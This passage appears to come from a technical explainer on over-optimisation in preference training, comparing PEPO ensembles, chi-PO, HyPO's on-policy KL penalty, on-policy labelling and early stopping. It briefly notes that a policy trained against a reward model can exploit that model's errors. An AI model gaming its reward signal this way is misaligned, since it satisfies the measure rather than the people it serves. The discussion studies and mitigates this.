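PEPO measures uncertainty by how much models disagree. It divides the comparisons into L separate subsets and trains one policy on each, using a version of DPO's loss that targets slightly smaller margins. It then combines the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns to each response, after adjusting for each policy's scale, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If one policy assigns a response a probability of 0.4 because a few labels happened to favour it, and another assigns it 0.01, the combined probability stays near the lower figure.

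The amount of data PEPO needs for its guarantee is proportional to the comparator's coverage coefficient C, even if π_ref did not generate the data and C is unknown. According to *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, when C is unknown, the amount needed grows as C² for χPO and C⁴ for DPO with a supervised term. However, the result covers only problems with a finite set of prompts and responses, and PEPO's data requirement also grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for free text.

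In the language-model tests, win rates rose and then stabilised once the ensemble had enough members (L = 2 for the 7B models and L = 3 for Llama). Larger ensembles did worse on the 7B models because each member had less data. The members share one frozen network and differ only in small adapters, which increase the parameter count by roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. Sharing the network saves memory but may cause the members to make the same mistakes, which an ensemble cannot detect.

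Most of the extra computation happens at generation. An exact sampler draws whole responses from one ensemble member and rejects those to which the others assign low probability. If the members overlap by only 10%, this takes ten attempts on average. The experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members token by token. Either way, PEPO produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained network, which makes it awkward to use before further training.

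### Penalties and labels on fresh responses

The remaining objection to these methods is that none of them uses responses generated by the policy during training. *The Importance of Online Data* addresses this with HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation), which keeps DPO's loss on the existing comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated from the current policy's own responses. The gradient of the penalty is the average of log ρ · ∇log π over those responses, so no annotator or reward model is needed.

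In the earlier example where probability had drifted to the unrated response y₃, about one fresh response in ten is y₃, and each time its log-ratio of 11.5 pushes its probability down strongly. This mechanism caused the fall in KL divergence in the 1.4-billion-parameter summarisation model mentioned earlier.

HyPO has to generate text throughout training, which is slower than scoring existing responses because a model generates tokens one at a time but can score a whole response in one pass. Nguyen and colleagues also describe explicit KL penalties as sensitive to their settings. HyPO's penalty is still KL, so it allows very large density ratios.

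A penalty on fresh samples lowers the probability of y₃ whether it is good or bad, and finding out which it is requires labels. If the policy produces y₃ 10% of the time, about 19% of new pairs contain it, so even 1,000 labelled comparisons provide a lot of information about its quality. On-policy comparisons can therefore correct a mistaken reward. They can also lead the policy to a good response that the original dataset missed, which no method limited to that dataset can reliably do.

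Kim, Yun and colleagues showed in their convergence results that, in theory, on-policy data can also greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. This saves labels but not work, because annotators have to be available between rounds of training. Huang and colleagues consider such feedback impractical in many settings. Developers often use a reward model as the annotator instead, but then the policy can exploit that model's errors.

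In experiments that Nguyen and colleagues cite, online methods also overoptimised as KL divergence grew, though less than offline methods. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the difference. If these findings hold, a method that repairs only the coverage problem, as χPO aims to do, may not close the whole gap between offline and online methods.

### Early stopping

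The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality declines. In the χPO experiment, DPO performed best after about half an epoch, and a full one-epoch run at β = 0.05 still did about as well as χPO. A developer who stopped there would have gained almost nothing by changing the link function.

It is difficult to know when to stop training, and developers often decide using the loss on held-out comparisons. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, chose checkpoints by validation loss and usually kept the one from the first epoch. Even so, in one scenario at β = 0.05, the 70B model began to end its answers by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β to 0.2 fixed this.

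The PEPO paper found that validation loss was a poor guide to win rate in its DPO runs on UltraFeedback. Higher loss tended to accompany better win rates, and the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the best one. This is possible because the loss measures how well the model predicts preference labels on existing responses, while the win rate measures how often the model's own responses are preferred.

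Using win rates to choose the checkpoint avoids that problem but requires new judgements. Evaluating 512 prompts every 250 steps would require about 5,600 judgements over two epochs of the summarisation run. With a language model as the judge, this is a small addition to the 92,900 training comparisons. Each win rate would still have a sampling error of about 2 percentage points, so the checkpoint with the highest win rate may rank first partly by chance.

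Stopping early may also matter less on other measures. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) evaluated Llama 3.1 8B after two and four epochs of DPO, using 39 tasks from a public leaderboard. The two-epoch model scored higher on 18 tasks and lower on 10, and its average lead was under one percentage point. These tasks have fixed answers, so the scores could fail to reflect a decline in the quality of open-ended writing.
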